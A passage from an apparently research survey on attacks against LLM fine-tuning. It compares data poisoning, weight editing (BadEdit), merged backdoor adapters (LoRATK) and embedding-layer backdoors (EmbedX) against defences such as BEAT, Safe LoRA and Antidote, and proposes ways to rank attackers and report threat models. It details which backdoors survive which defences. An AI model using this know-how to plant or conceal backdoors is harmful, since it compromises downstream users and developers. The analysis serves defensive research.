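| None | Refusing ordinary requests | 10% | Not applicable | 24.4% to 27.0% |
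| A long quotation | Answering harmful requests | 4.5% | 56% to 96% | 0% to 78% |

Attacks triggered by a topic changed 64% to 72% of the relevant answers, while the brand attack affected at most 7.4% with ten times as much poisoned data. The topic attacks poisoned 1% of the data, which is 520 examples in a dataset of 52,000. Those examples all concern one topic, so they form a consistent pattern, whereas the brand attack has to change answers on every topic. The two attacks also teach different behaviour, so the trigger may not explain the whole difference.

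Only the code attack achieved its goal. The attack on the politician was meant to produce negative answers but produced mostly positive ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause was either the language model that wrote the poisoned examples or the one that judged the answers. If the examples were positive, the experiment still shows that a small amount of data can shift a model's opinions, but not that this attacker could choose the direction.

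Poisoning more examples can hurt the attacker by making the backdoor easier to detect. In a test of computer-use agents, poisoning half the examples made all five models perform a malicious action whenever the trigger appeared. Four of them also performed it on 70% to 100% of ordinary tasks, which any reasonable test would have exposed. When about 17% of the examples were poisoned, Llama 3.2 1B performed the action on 90% of triggered tasks and no others, but the backdoor failed completely on the base version of Qwen3 4B. A supplier who can't test the victim's model would struggle to find the right amount.

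For poisoned weights, Li and colleagues tested BadEdit, which changes a few of a model's weights directly so that a trigger makes the model give a chosen label. They measured success only on inputs that the model had first classified correctly. The edit had a notable effect in three of six settings:

| Model | Sentiment | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.7% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.7% | 40.0% |
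| Qwen3 4B | 10.9% | 0% |

The original work reported near-perfect success on GPT-2. Li and colleagues suggest that the deeper networks of newer models dilute a local edit. Depth seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Llama 3.2 1B has only 16 layers, and they say the original attack also worked on Llama 2 13B, which has 40. A simpler problem is that some of the models could hardly do the tasks. After the edit, Llama 3.2 3B correctly classified 49.9% of ordinary sentences (guessing would give about 50%) and 32.3% of news items (guessing would give about 25%). The 40.0% may therefore be based on few inputs.

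The researchers also applied Vaccine, BackdoorAlign and RepNoise before editing the weights. BackdoorAlign reduced the 40.0% to zero, while Vaccine raised the 20.7% to 40.0%. All three defences were designed to resist later fine-tuning, which BadEdit doesn't use. Because the defences came before the edit, these results give little evidence of whether a victim could repair weights that arrived already poisoned.

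In the LoRATK attack, a supplier trains one backdoor adapter and merges it with a useful adapter that people already want. Merging takes no further training, so the supplier can repeat it with little compute. In a test on the instruction-trained Qwen3 4B, the merged adapter cut the refusal rate from 98–99% to 9–10%. Accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions fell only from 73.4% to about 72.4%, too little for a user to notice.

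The same test on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct is uninformative, because the model refused at most 2% of the requests even before the merge. Li and colleagues also don't report how often the merged Qwen model refuses harmful requests without the trigger. This matters to a supplier because if the model had stopped refusing those too, a basic safety test would catch it.

### Three defences and what they need

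A victim can run only the defences that fit their access, a limit set out in the two-sided model. Three defences from the post-tuning phase illustrate the range:

| Defence | Access | Resources | What has to be true of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAT | Text outputs | A harmful request that the model reliably refuses, and a small model that compares sentences | The trigger makes the model stop refusing |
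| Safe LoRA | The adapter | Base and instruct weights of the same model; no data | The harm lies in the adapter, away from the direction of safety training |
| Antidote | Full weights | Harmful requests with harmful answers | The harm depends on weights that are highly active on those samples |

**BEAT.** Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, designed BEAT for a developer who builds an application on somebody else's hosted model and sees only text. BEAT relies on the fact that a trigger for general misbehaviour affects every harmful request in the prompt, including one that the defender has put there. The defender picks a harmful request as a probe, chosen because the model refuses it consistently, and collects ten answers to it. For each incoming user input, the defender joins the input to the probe, collects ten more answers, and measures how far the two sets differ:

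D = min over f of Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢⱼ · d(Yᵢ, Y′ⱼ)

Yᵢ are the answers to the probe alone, Y′ⱼ are the answers to the probe with the input attached, and d is the difference in meaning between two answers. The numbers fᵢⱼ are chosen to match the two sets of answers with the smallest total difference in meaning, where each answer has a weight of one tenth. If D exceeds a chosen limit, the defender blocks the input.

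In an invented example, the model refuses the bare probe in all ten trials, but with a user's input attached it refuses six times and complies four times. If two refusals differ by 0 and a refusal differs from a compliant answer by 0.8, then D = 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, and BEAT would block the input under a limit of 0.2. BEAT uses only about the first ten words of each answer, because refusals usually appear there and the rest adds noise.

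In the original tests, BEAT detected every triggered input while wrongly flagging 5% of clean ones. The models were instruction-trained versions of Llama and Mistral with 7 or 8 billion parameters, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and five backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B. Yi and colleagues also report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random triggered input scores higher than a random clean one. It averaged 99.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Yi and colleagues also tested two adaptive attackers. Poisoning fewer examples hardly affected detection, but using sentence structure as the trigger lowered the AUROC to 93.7%.

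If triggers were rare, most of BEAT's alarms would still be false, as with the screening of uploads.

**Safe LoRA.** Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, define the correction that a hosted provider can also apply to a customer's adapter. For each layer, the defender subtracts the base model's weights from the instruct model's:

V = W_instruct − W_base

The defender then computes how much of the adapter's update ΔW lies in the directions that V covers:

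ΔW′ = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ ΔW

For each layer, the defender compares the update ΔW with ΔW′, its projection onto V. If the cosine of the angle between them is below a threshold τ, the defender replaces ΔW with ΔW′, and otherwise leaves the layer as it is. For example, suppose that V points along the first of two axes and τ is 0.5. An update of (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with its projection, so the defender keeps it. An update of (0.28, 0.96) has a cosine of 0.28, so the defender replaces it with (0.28, 0).

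Hsu and colleagues use an approximation that is about 250 times faster than the exact calculation and worked slightly better in their comparison. After training on 100 harmful examples and correction with the approximation, Llama 2 7B Chat scored about 1.06 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Correcting about 11% of the layers was enough for that model, while Llama 3 8B Instruct needed up to 35%.

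The method takes little compute, but V also includes everything else the model learned from instruction training, such as how to hold a conversation, so an update can resemble V without being safe. The developers tested the method only with adapters on the attention layers, which determine how the model relates different parts of a text. An adapter can also change the feed-forward layers, which process each token's vector separately.

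**Antidote.** Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, remove weights from a finished model. (Their method is unrelated to AntiDote, the defence against harmful adapters by Sanyal, Ray and Mandal.) The defender runs harmful samples through the model and gives each weight w a score:

score = average over the samples of |w| · ‖X‖

The defender scores each weight by multiplying its size by the size of the signal that reaches it. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a signal of 4 scores 2.0, while a weight of 2 with a signal of 0.1 scores 0.2. The defender then sets the highest-scoring weights to zero, by default the top 20%. Because this happens after training, the defender doesn't need to know the learning rate or the number of passes over the data.

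The score measures how much a weight contributes to harmful text without subtracting how much it contributes to ordinary text, so some of the deleted weights may also be needed for ordinary text.

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues developed Antidote for providers of hosted services and tested it on attacks without a trigger. When 20% of the customer's data was harmful, pruning with 2,000 harmful samples reduced the share of harmful answers from 79.4% to 64.6%, and accuracy on the customer's task fell by less than two points. When none of the data was harmful, pruning didn't help; the share was 52.3% before and 52.9% after. Antidote therefore offered only modest protection even in the setting it was built for, because a model that still gives harmful answers to almost two thirds of harmful requests isn't safe to deploy.

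### Pairing defences with attacks from other phases

A victim doesn't know which attack to expect, so a defence may face one its developers never considered. Li and colleagues tested several defences against such attacks. They first tried to repair models that had learned from poisoned data to answer harmful requests after a long quotation. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests when this trigger was present, before and after repair. "Safety training" means further training on 50 refusals of harmful requests.

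| Model | Safety training | Antidote | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 84% → 86% | 94% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96% → 100% | 64% → 98% | 74% → 62% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 82% → 88% | 84% → 44% | 80% → 70% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64% → 72% | 70% → 70% | 62% → 36% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 56% → 6% | 4% → 6% | 8% → 0% |

Antidote helped substantially only on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, where triggered success fell from 84% to 44%. On the base version of the same model, triggered success rose from 64% to 98%, and compliance without the trigger rose from 4% to 88%. In Antidote's original setup, the model gets safety training before fine-tuning, so there is safe behaviour left to recover after pruning. The base model had little safe behaviour, and pruning seems to have destroyed it.

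The 98% figure may also overstate how useful the model became to an attacker. The test counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. Li and colleagues say that the pruned model had nearly lost the ability to respond normally, so some of the successes may have been gibberish.

Antidote did nothing for the base version of Qwen3 4B, perhaps because the harmful samples used for scoring don't contain the trigger, so the weights that respond to it need not score highly. A lack of safety training can't explain the result, because the model refused every harmful request that came without the trigger.

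Safe LoRA lowered the attack's success rate on triggered prompts for four of the five models and never caused a collapse like Antidote's. Correcting an update in the wrong direction probably does less damage than deleting weights. But the two Llama models with 3 billion parameters still complied with triggered prompts 62% and 70% of the time.

Safe LoRA did little against the merged adapter, lowering the attack's success rate by at most 4 percentage points from starting rates between 90% and 96%. The backdoor in that adapter lies entirely in the feed-forward layers, while Hsu and colleagues had tested Safe LoRA on attention layers. Li and colleagues believe that safety training mainly changes the attention layers, which would leave V with little information about harm elsewhere, but they didn't measure this directly. Researchers could test this explanation by putting the same backdoor in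 the attention layers and seeing whether Safe LoRA then removes it.

BEAT also failed against the quotation backdoor, although its developers had detected a trigger of this kind on larger models. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 0% to 2% of triggered inputs:

| Model | AUROC | Triggered inputs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.6% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 74.4% | 2% |
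| Qwen3 4B | 9.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 49.2% | 0% |

BEAT relies on the model refusing the probe until a trigger appears, so Li and colleagues attribute its failures to base models without safety training. This explanation fits Llama 3.2 1B, which seldom refused anything. It is less convincing for Qwen3 4B, which refused harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. BEAT should detect that contrast, but its AUROC on this model was 9.9%, meaning that clean inputs nearly always disturbed the probe more than triggered ones did. In two of the three repair tests with the instruct version of Qwen, the backdoor worked at most 8% of the time, so BEAT may have had hardly anything to detect.

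### A backdoor in the embedding layer

EmbedX is an attack that changes a model's embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a vector, so that several different tokens can act as the same trigger. In all 18 tests by Li and colleagues, it made the model give a label the attacker chose, while accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 90% to 96%. The attacker needs full access to the weights, which the supplier of a base model has.

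BEAT caught 0% to 2% of these triggers at a false-alarm rate of 5%. This is unsurprising, because the backdoor changes a sentiment or news label, which should not affect the refusals BEAT relies on. The AUROC alone could mislead a reader about Qwen3 4B on news topics, where it was 92.6% even though BEAT caught only 1% of the triggers. About five of the 100 clean inputs must have scored higher than nearly every triggered one, so a threshold that limited false alarms to 5% missed almost all the triggers.

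Neither of the two repair methods, Safe LoRA and Antidote, edits the embedding layer. Safe LoRA left the trigger working about 100% of the time in three of six settings, and between 51% and 80% of the time in two more. It removed the backdoor only from Llama 3.2 1B on news topics. Antidote had almost no effect on the Llama models. On Qwen3 4B, it lowered the trigger's success rate by 37 and 55 percentage points in two settings. In the setting with the 55-point drop, accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell from 48.0% to 37.5%, so part of the apparent repair may be damage to the model.

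Li and colleagues also applied Vaccine, BackdoorAlign and RepNoise before the attack, testing each defence on three models with three trigger tokens per model. The triggers worked 100% of the time in 24 of the 27 cases and 98% of the time in the other three. These defences target harmful training, which doesn't include teaching a model to mislabel a film review.

A defender using Safe LoRA, which already requires the official base weights, might have caught the attack more simply by comparing the two models' embedding layers directly. An ordinary LoRA adapter doesn't change the embedding layer, so an unexplained difference would be suspicious. The comparison would be less useful for a fully fine-tuned model, whose embeddings may have changed for legitimate reasons, and the attack's developers might find a way to hide their changes there. Li and colleagues recommend work on monitoring this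 layer but didn't test such a defence.

### How far to trust the comparisons

The models in these tests had at most 4 billion parameters, and some attacks and defences behave differently on larger ones. One attack poisons data in a single language so that the backdoor also works in others. Li and colleagues found no such transfer in any of 24 tests, whereas the original work reported success rates above 90% on larger models. Small models may make this attack look less dangerous than it is. They may also make the BEAT defence look less effective than it is, since its developers used larger models that reliably refused the probe.

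The repair tests used only 50 harmful requests, so each answer counts for two percentage points. If a model's true success rate were 50%, the rate measured on 50 requests would usually fall between 36% and 64%. Antidote's improvement from 84% to 44% is 20 fewer harmful answers, too many to attribute to the choice of requests. Safe LoRA's improvement from 80% to 70% is only five fewer, and the change from 4% to 6% on Qwen3 4B Instruct is one more.

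The starting values are a more serious problem. The same attack on Qwen3 4B Instruct succeeded in 28 of 50 answers (56%) before safety training, 2 (4%) before Antidote and 4 (8%) before Safe LoRA. That spread is far too wide to come from sampling the requests, and Li and colleagues don't explain it. The backdoor may have worked in one training run and failed in the others, or the tests may have differed in some unreported way. Either way, Safe LoRA's reduction from 8% to 0% is no evidence that it can remove a working backdoor from this model. Safety training looks much better because it reduced the rate from 56% to 6%, but two of the other tests started at about 6% before any repair.

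Other baseline figures show similar differences. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct refused 74% and 82% of harmful requests in two tests of the untouched model, but at most 2% before the adapter merge. Qwen3 4B with the embedding backdoor classified 90.0% of news items correctly before Safe LoRA but only 50.5% before Antidote. Some of these tests used different requests, and perhaps different settings, but the gaps are larger than many of the effects attributed to the defences. Li and colleagues also do not report how much their figures vary between training runs.

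Some conclusions don't depend on the exact figures. A repair that never changes the embedding layer can't restore it, and a detector that looks for lost refusals can't be expected to find a trigger that changes only a label. The results are much weaker evidence about which defence works best against the quotation backdoor, because Antidote and Safe LoRA often started from models that behaved differently. To settle this, researchers would have to apply each repair to copies of the same poisoned model, repeat the poisoning with several random seeds, and check whether the answers without a refusal are harmful.

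## When results from different cases can be compared

The repair tests on poisoned models were hard to compare even though one team ran them all. Results from different cases are even harder to compare, because the attacker and the defender change as well as the defence. The table lists the six cases side by side.

| Case | Attacker's goal | Access | Knowledge | Budget | Defender's control | Defender's resources | Who moves last |
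|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights, limited budget | Harmful help | Full weights | Has harmful data; may know the defence | A fixed number of training steps | Before release | Examples of harm, but not the attacker's | Attacker |
| Released weights, continued training | Useful harmful answers | Full weights | Has harmful data; ignores the defence | Chosen after release; 3,375 steps in the tests | Before release | Examples similar to the attacker's | Attacker |
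| Released weights, many attempts | Useful harmful answers | Full weights and activations | Published attacks and the result of each attempt | 40 attempts per fine-tuning attack in the tests | Before release | Harmful and ordinary examples | Attacker |
| Worst-case test before release | The most capable help with biological threats or cyberattacks | Full weights, a browser and a terminal | Expert in machine learning | Computing time worth a seven-figure sum | Before release, including the decision to release | Own training software, specialist data, outside reviewers | Attacker |
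| Hosted service | Harmful answers, or blame for the provider | Data upload and the model's answers | The kind of defence, but not its secrets | No stated limit; often 100 harmful examples in the tests | Before, during and after training | The customer's data; safe and harmful examples | Provider |
| Third-party supplier | Usually a hidden, lasting backdoor | Some of the data, the base weights or an adapter | The kind of task or the base model, but not the victim's settings | From about 15 examples to half of a dataset | From the arrival of the data, weights or adapter | Examples of harm; sometimes official weights | Victim |

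The attacker moves last in the four cases where strangers can download the weights. In the other two, the defender can still respond to what the attacker has done.

### Ordering the attackers

One attacker is at least as strong as another if they can carry out every action the other can. An action here means a complete plan, including the data, training method, settings and number of attempts. The stronger attacker can follow different steps as long as they can produce the same result. *SoK* (2024) takes a similar approach to ordering attackers by what they know about a classifier. Its proofs rely on finding an efficient way to derive one kind of knowledge from another.

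Other fields of security have long used such orderings. *Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* (2008) examines how a wireless device can detect which other devices are in range. It calls one attacker weaker than another if everything that can happen under the first can also happen under the second, in every setting and for every protocol. The paper proves that one protocol is correct against the strongest attacker it considers, and that the task is impossible in some conditions even against the weakest. Each proof therefore also covers all the attackers in between.

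The two rules below apply this idea to fine-tuning. They are an original derivation, not a result from the fine-tuning papers, and they hold only for a fixed goal and a fixed defender. Let S_A and S_B be the sets of actions open to attackers A and B, let h(d, a) be the harm that action a achieves against defence d, and let φ be the threshold for success. If A is at least as strong as B, S_A contains all of S_B, so

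max over a in S_B of h(d, a) ≤ max over a in S_A of h(d, a)

Adding options can't make the best option worse. Two rules follow:

- If no action open to A takes the harm above φ, no action open to B does either. Protection against the stronger attacker covers the weaker one.
- If some action open to B takes the harm above φ, A can take the same action. A weaker attacker's success is open to the stronger one.

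A strong attacker's success doesn't show that a weaker attacker would succeed, and a weak attacker's failure doesn't show that a stronger one would fail. The rules also assume that attackers can leave some abilities unused. *Secure Neighbor Discovery in Wireless Networks* relies on a similar condition, that hostile devices may stay silent.

Many pairs of attackers cannot be ranked, because each can do something the other cannot. For example, the attacker in the tests of continued training had one run of 3,375 steps on 9,000 examples, while the attacker in the tests of many attempts had 40 runs, each of at most 1,024 steps on 1,350 examples. A defence that stops one of these attackers might fail against the other.

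Security protocol researchers deal with this by listing every attacker against which a claim holds. *Trust a Few* (2026) describes work that uses software to check each protocol against a family of attackers. One protocol ranks above another if its list contains the other's list. If neither list contains the other, the protocols cannot be compared. The paper also describes work by Jacomme and Kremer, who built such a family for multi-factor authentication from separate abilities, such as phishing or malware on a device. Fine-tuning researchers could build a similar family from the rows of the template.

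### Passing a test is not protection

The second rule needs less evidence than the first, because one successful attack is enough to apply it. The first rule applies only if every action open to the stronger attacker fails, and no finite set of tests can establish that.

The problem gets worse as the attacker gets stronger, because there is more to test. Rando and colleagues say that an attacker who can retrain a model is strictly more powerful than one who can only change its input, and that the space of possible weight changes often has about 1,000 times as many dimensions as the input space. A test of the stronger attacker may therefore cover a much smaller share of what that attacker could do.

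An attacker who has the model's weights can also train on harmless data, but a test that uses only harmful data doesn't cover this attack. Data without harmful questions was enough to weaken RepNoise, for example. A defence could therefore pass a test labelled "full weights" and then fail against a weaker attacker, such as a customer of a hosted fine-tuning service whose upload looks harmless.

Tests of a stronger attacker can still be informative about a weaker one. Anyone who can change a model's weights can also write prompts for it, so they are by definition at least as strong as someone who can only write prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that the success of some attacks on weights or internal activations correlates with the success of held-out prompt attacks. This correlation can help evaluators estimate risk, but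 a prompt attack may still work on a model that resisted tampering.

### Three pairs of cases

**From released weights to a hosted customer.** Suppose that nobody who holds a model's weights can make it harmful within a certain budget. A hosted customer who can only upload data can't do so either, because a holder of the weights could run the same training on the same data. The conclusion needs four conditions:

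- The service starts from the same defended weights.
- Both attackers have the same goal and threshold.
- The service doesn't train for longer than the budget in the original claim.
- The provider's own additions, such as a repair after training, don't weaken the defence.

The condition about goals excludes the customer who wants to make the provider liable, since a weight holder has no provider to blame.

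Defences built into the weights before release are relevant to both open and hosted models, which is one reason to work on them and why *TamperBench* concentrates on them. If a customer can compromise a hosted model by fine-tuning it, someone who steals the weights can do the same. Ten harmful examples were enough for a customer to compromise GPT-3.5, so a thief with the same weights could have done it too.

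A defence that fails on released weights may still work in a hosted service. In *TamperBench*, for example, Booster failed against the full attack but worked on one model against a much weaker attack whose limits a provider could enforce.

**From a provider's screening to released weights.** Screening isn't built into the weights, so a person who downloads the model can ignore it. The rules don't help here, because releasing the weights makes the attacker stronger and leaves the defender unable to act later.

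The same applies to defences such as Antibody, which work partly through the weights and partly through the provider's training. Zloczower and colleagues therefore consider only the components a developer can apply before release.

**From a poisoner to either of the others.** A poisoner usually wants a hidden, lasting backdoor in somebody else's model, while a weight holder wants harmful answers from a private copy. The harm in the formula is therefore a different quantity for each attacker and falls on a different victim, so neither rule applies. For example, Vaccine, BackdoorAlign and RepNoise are designed to resist harmful retraining, but they hardly affected a backdoor in the embedding layer.

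Narrowing the question can make two different attackers comparable. Suppose a poisoner and a malicious hosted customer both want the finished model to answer harmful requests without any trigger. The poisoner controls some of the uploaded examples, while the customer controls all of them. If the provider's defences are the same in both cases and the poisoner's victim adds none, the customer is at least as strong as the poisoner. If the victim inspects the data or tests the model, the two attackers face different defences and the comparison no longer holds.

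### Choosing a defence against the best reply

A developer who is about to release weights has to choose a defence before seeing the attack. In symbols, the developer wants

min over d of [ max over a in S of h(d, a) ], subject to g(d) ≥ u

S is the set of actions the attacker can take, g(d) is how useful the defended model is to ordinary users, and u is the lowest usefulness the developer will accept. The inner maximum is the attacker's best reply to the defence.

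In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the defender tries to preserve performance on ordinary tasks while minimizing the attack success rate after the attacker fine-tunes the model on data the defender hasn't seen. The attacker here always uses ordinary supervised training, so a solution wouldn't necessarily protect against fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

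*Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) presents a defence against people who remove a model's refusals by editing its weights or activations. The paper treats the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other sees the choice before replying. The attacker chooses the action with the highest value of

A − λ · max(0, τ − U) − c

A is the attack success rate, U is the model's capability after the attack, τ is the capability the attacker wants to keep, λ is the penalty for each point of capability below τ, and c is the cost of the attack. Suppose that τ is 6 on a ten-point scale, λ is 0.2, and c is 0.1 for every attack. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time but cuts capability to 4 is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × (6 − 4) − 0.1 = 0.3. An attack that succeeds 50% of the time and leaves capability at 6 is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the attacker prefers it.

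The value of τ is an assumption that can change the result. *TamperBench* found even higher harmfulness when it allowed attacks to reduce a model's capability by up to 20% instead of 10%.

The attacker's minimum applies to the model after the attack, while the defender's applies to the model before it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports that a rival defence, ReFAT, scored 2.46 on a conversation test in the first phase of an attack, and treats ReFAT's low attack success rate as the result of making the model less useful. But a loss of usefulness during an attack may hurt only the attacker, so the defender needs a score from before the attack to check the limit u.

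A hosted provider can also reply to the customer, which adds a third step:

min over d, max over a, min over r, of h(d, a, r)

Here r is the provider's reply, such as repairing the model or closing the account. Since the provider can always do nothing, a well-chosen reply can't increase the harm. In practice the provider doesn't observe h directly and may choose badly. For example, a repair may damage the model, or a false alarm may shut out an honest customer. The usefulness limit therefore has to cover the replies as well as the original defence.

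### How the budget can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, two defences leave the model equally useful, and both meet the developer's limit. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answers after the best attack within each budget.

| Attacker's budget | Defence X | Defence Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 5% | 20% |
| 1,000 steps | 60% | 30% |

Defence X is better than Y against an attacker with 100 steps, but worse against one with 1,000. Tests at only the smaller budget would favour X, even if the measurements were accurate. If the developer can tolerate 40%, Y is acceptable at both budgets and X only at 100 steps, so a developer who is unsure of the attacker's budget should choose Y.

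*GAUGE* (2026) gives a vocabulary for such comparisons in cryptography, where the strength of a scheme depends on what the attacker's resources cost. Within a stated range of cost models, one scheme may be stronger than another under every model, stronger under some and equally strong under the rest, or stronger under some and weaker under others. The paper points out that a claim that a scheme belongs to a security category relies on a range of cost models that people almost never state. Claims that one fine-tuning defence beats another often rely on an unstated range too.

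### A parallel from distillation

Research on distillation has a similar problem with unstated attackers. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the answers of a stronger teacher model. A company that sells access to the teacher may want to stop competitors from copying it this way. Some defences alter the teacher's answers so that the student learns less from them.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, describe the attacker in three parts:

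- The query budget is the total number of requests that the attacker can send to the teacher.
- The data budget is the number of different prompts that the attacker has.
- The interface profile describes what the attacker can send, how the provider processes the answer, and what comes back.

The number of queries matters separately from the number of distinct prompts because an attacker can send the same prompt several times. Fine-tuning has a similar distinction between training steps and distinct examples. Zloczower and colleagues, for instance, varied how long the attacker trained but kept the same 9,000 examples, so their results don't show the effect of more varied data.

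Libon and colleagues tested a defence called antidistillation sampling, which changes the probabilities from which the teacher picks each word. The original evaluation had reported that the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. The attacker in that evaluation sent each of 5,231 school mathematics problems once. Libon and colleagues kept the defence the same and changed only the assumed attacker. When they doubled the number of queries, the student nearly recovered its full accuracy at the three weakest of five settings. Letting the attacker choose how each answer began added about five percentage points more.

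*The Distillation Game* (2026) found a similar effect with students that adapt to the defence. Against leading defences, an adaptive student's accuracy was roughly 50% higher, in relative terms, than a passive student's. The advantage of slower defences over a faster one also narrowed. On one mathematics test, the faster defence multiplied the teacher's running time by about 1.6, compared with 2.9 for the leading defence.

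Libon and colleagues also propose giving the attacker at least as many queries as an honest user would need, since a defence that makes the teacher less accurate forces honest users to ask again. If each answer were correct 80% of the time, an honest user would need 1.25 queries per problem on average, or about 6,500 for the whole set. The same reasoning could apply to a hosted fine-tuning service. If honest customers need 20 passes through their data, a test should also give the attacker 20.

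The interface profile applies to one provider at one time. Some providers let users write the opening words of the model's answer, but Anthropic removed this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Many providers have also stopped returning token probabilities, which were once widely available. Libon and colleagues therefore recommend testing a defence again whenever its interface changes. Hosted fine-tuning changes too, so a result for OpenAI's service will no longer describe any current attacker once the company stops accepting new training jobs in January 2027.

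The parallel doesn't extend to computation on the attacker's own machines. Libon and colleagues exclude all of this computation because the provider can't restrict it, which is sensible when the attacker's main constraint is access to the teacher. For an attacker who holds released weights, local computation is one of the main constraints, so a threat model has to include it.

### Objections to a common template

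One objection is that a single template hides real differences between cases. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks and defences, and it analyses scenarios such as chatbots, agents and fine-tuned models separately because the relevant threats depend on how people use a model and how they design the system around it. Two teams can also both write "harmful answers" in the same row of the template while using different judges and different ideas of harm.

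Cases don't have to be alike to share a template, however. Answering the same questions about each case can show that two results are not comparable, as with the poisoner and the weight holder, whose success rates a reader might otherwise compare. The objection still holds for vague entries, since nobody can rank two attackers when the template describes only in general terms what each can do.

Others may object that testing against the strongest attacker makes every defence look useless. All 21 models in *TamperBench* became harmful under at least one attack, so reporting only the worst case would give developers little information about which defences are improving. Rando and colleagues similarly consider the threat models overly strong in research on removing knowledge from models. They recommend studying formal, limited problems, much as researchers once studied small changes to the pixels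 of an image. They also note the opposing view that researchers have avoided artificial limits because they want to address real attackers.

Because attackers can be ordered by strength, a defence that works against a limited attacker also works against all weaker ones, even if a stronger attacker defeats it. Papers can report results for attackers of several strengths to show where a defence stops working. But once the weights are public, the developer can't enforce any limits on attackers, so a result against a weak attacker is a poor guide to whether to release the weights.

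The hardest objection to answer is that researchers can choose convenient assumptions. A team could fill in every row honestly and still pick the one attacker that its defence can stop. *TamperBench* cites a review by Casper and colleagues, who found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defences withstood only several hundred when other teams tested them.

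No template can prevent this, but stating an assumption makes it easier to challenge. Libon and colleagues suggest basing the budget on what a real attacker could spend compared with their next-best option, rather than on the size of a convenient dataset. Zloczower and colleagues cite an older check by Carlini and colleagues, which involves plotting the attack's success against its length and confirming that doubling the length doesn't increase success. Carlini and colleagues also observed that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps of an attack but not 1,000.

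### What a paper should report

1. Every row of the template, with the exact model and, for a hosted service, the date of the test and the features of the interface.
2. The reason for the attacker's budget, including what the attacker could do instead for the same money.
3. Harmfulness and capability throughout the attack, from release to at least twice the claimed budget.
4. The worst result as well as the average, with the number of attempts, seeds and settings tried.
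5. An undefended copy of the model under the same attacks.
6. At least one attack by someone who knows the defence, and what that person knew.
7. The cost to ordinary users before any attack and, where they can fine-tune the model, after harmless fine-tuning.
8. The parts of the defence that would remain if the weights became public, with separate results for those parts.
9. The weaker attackers that the claim covers, and the stronger or different ones that it doesn't.
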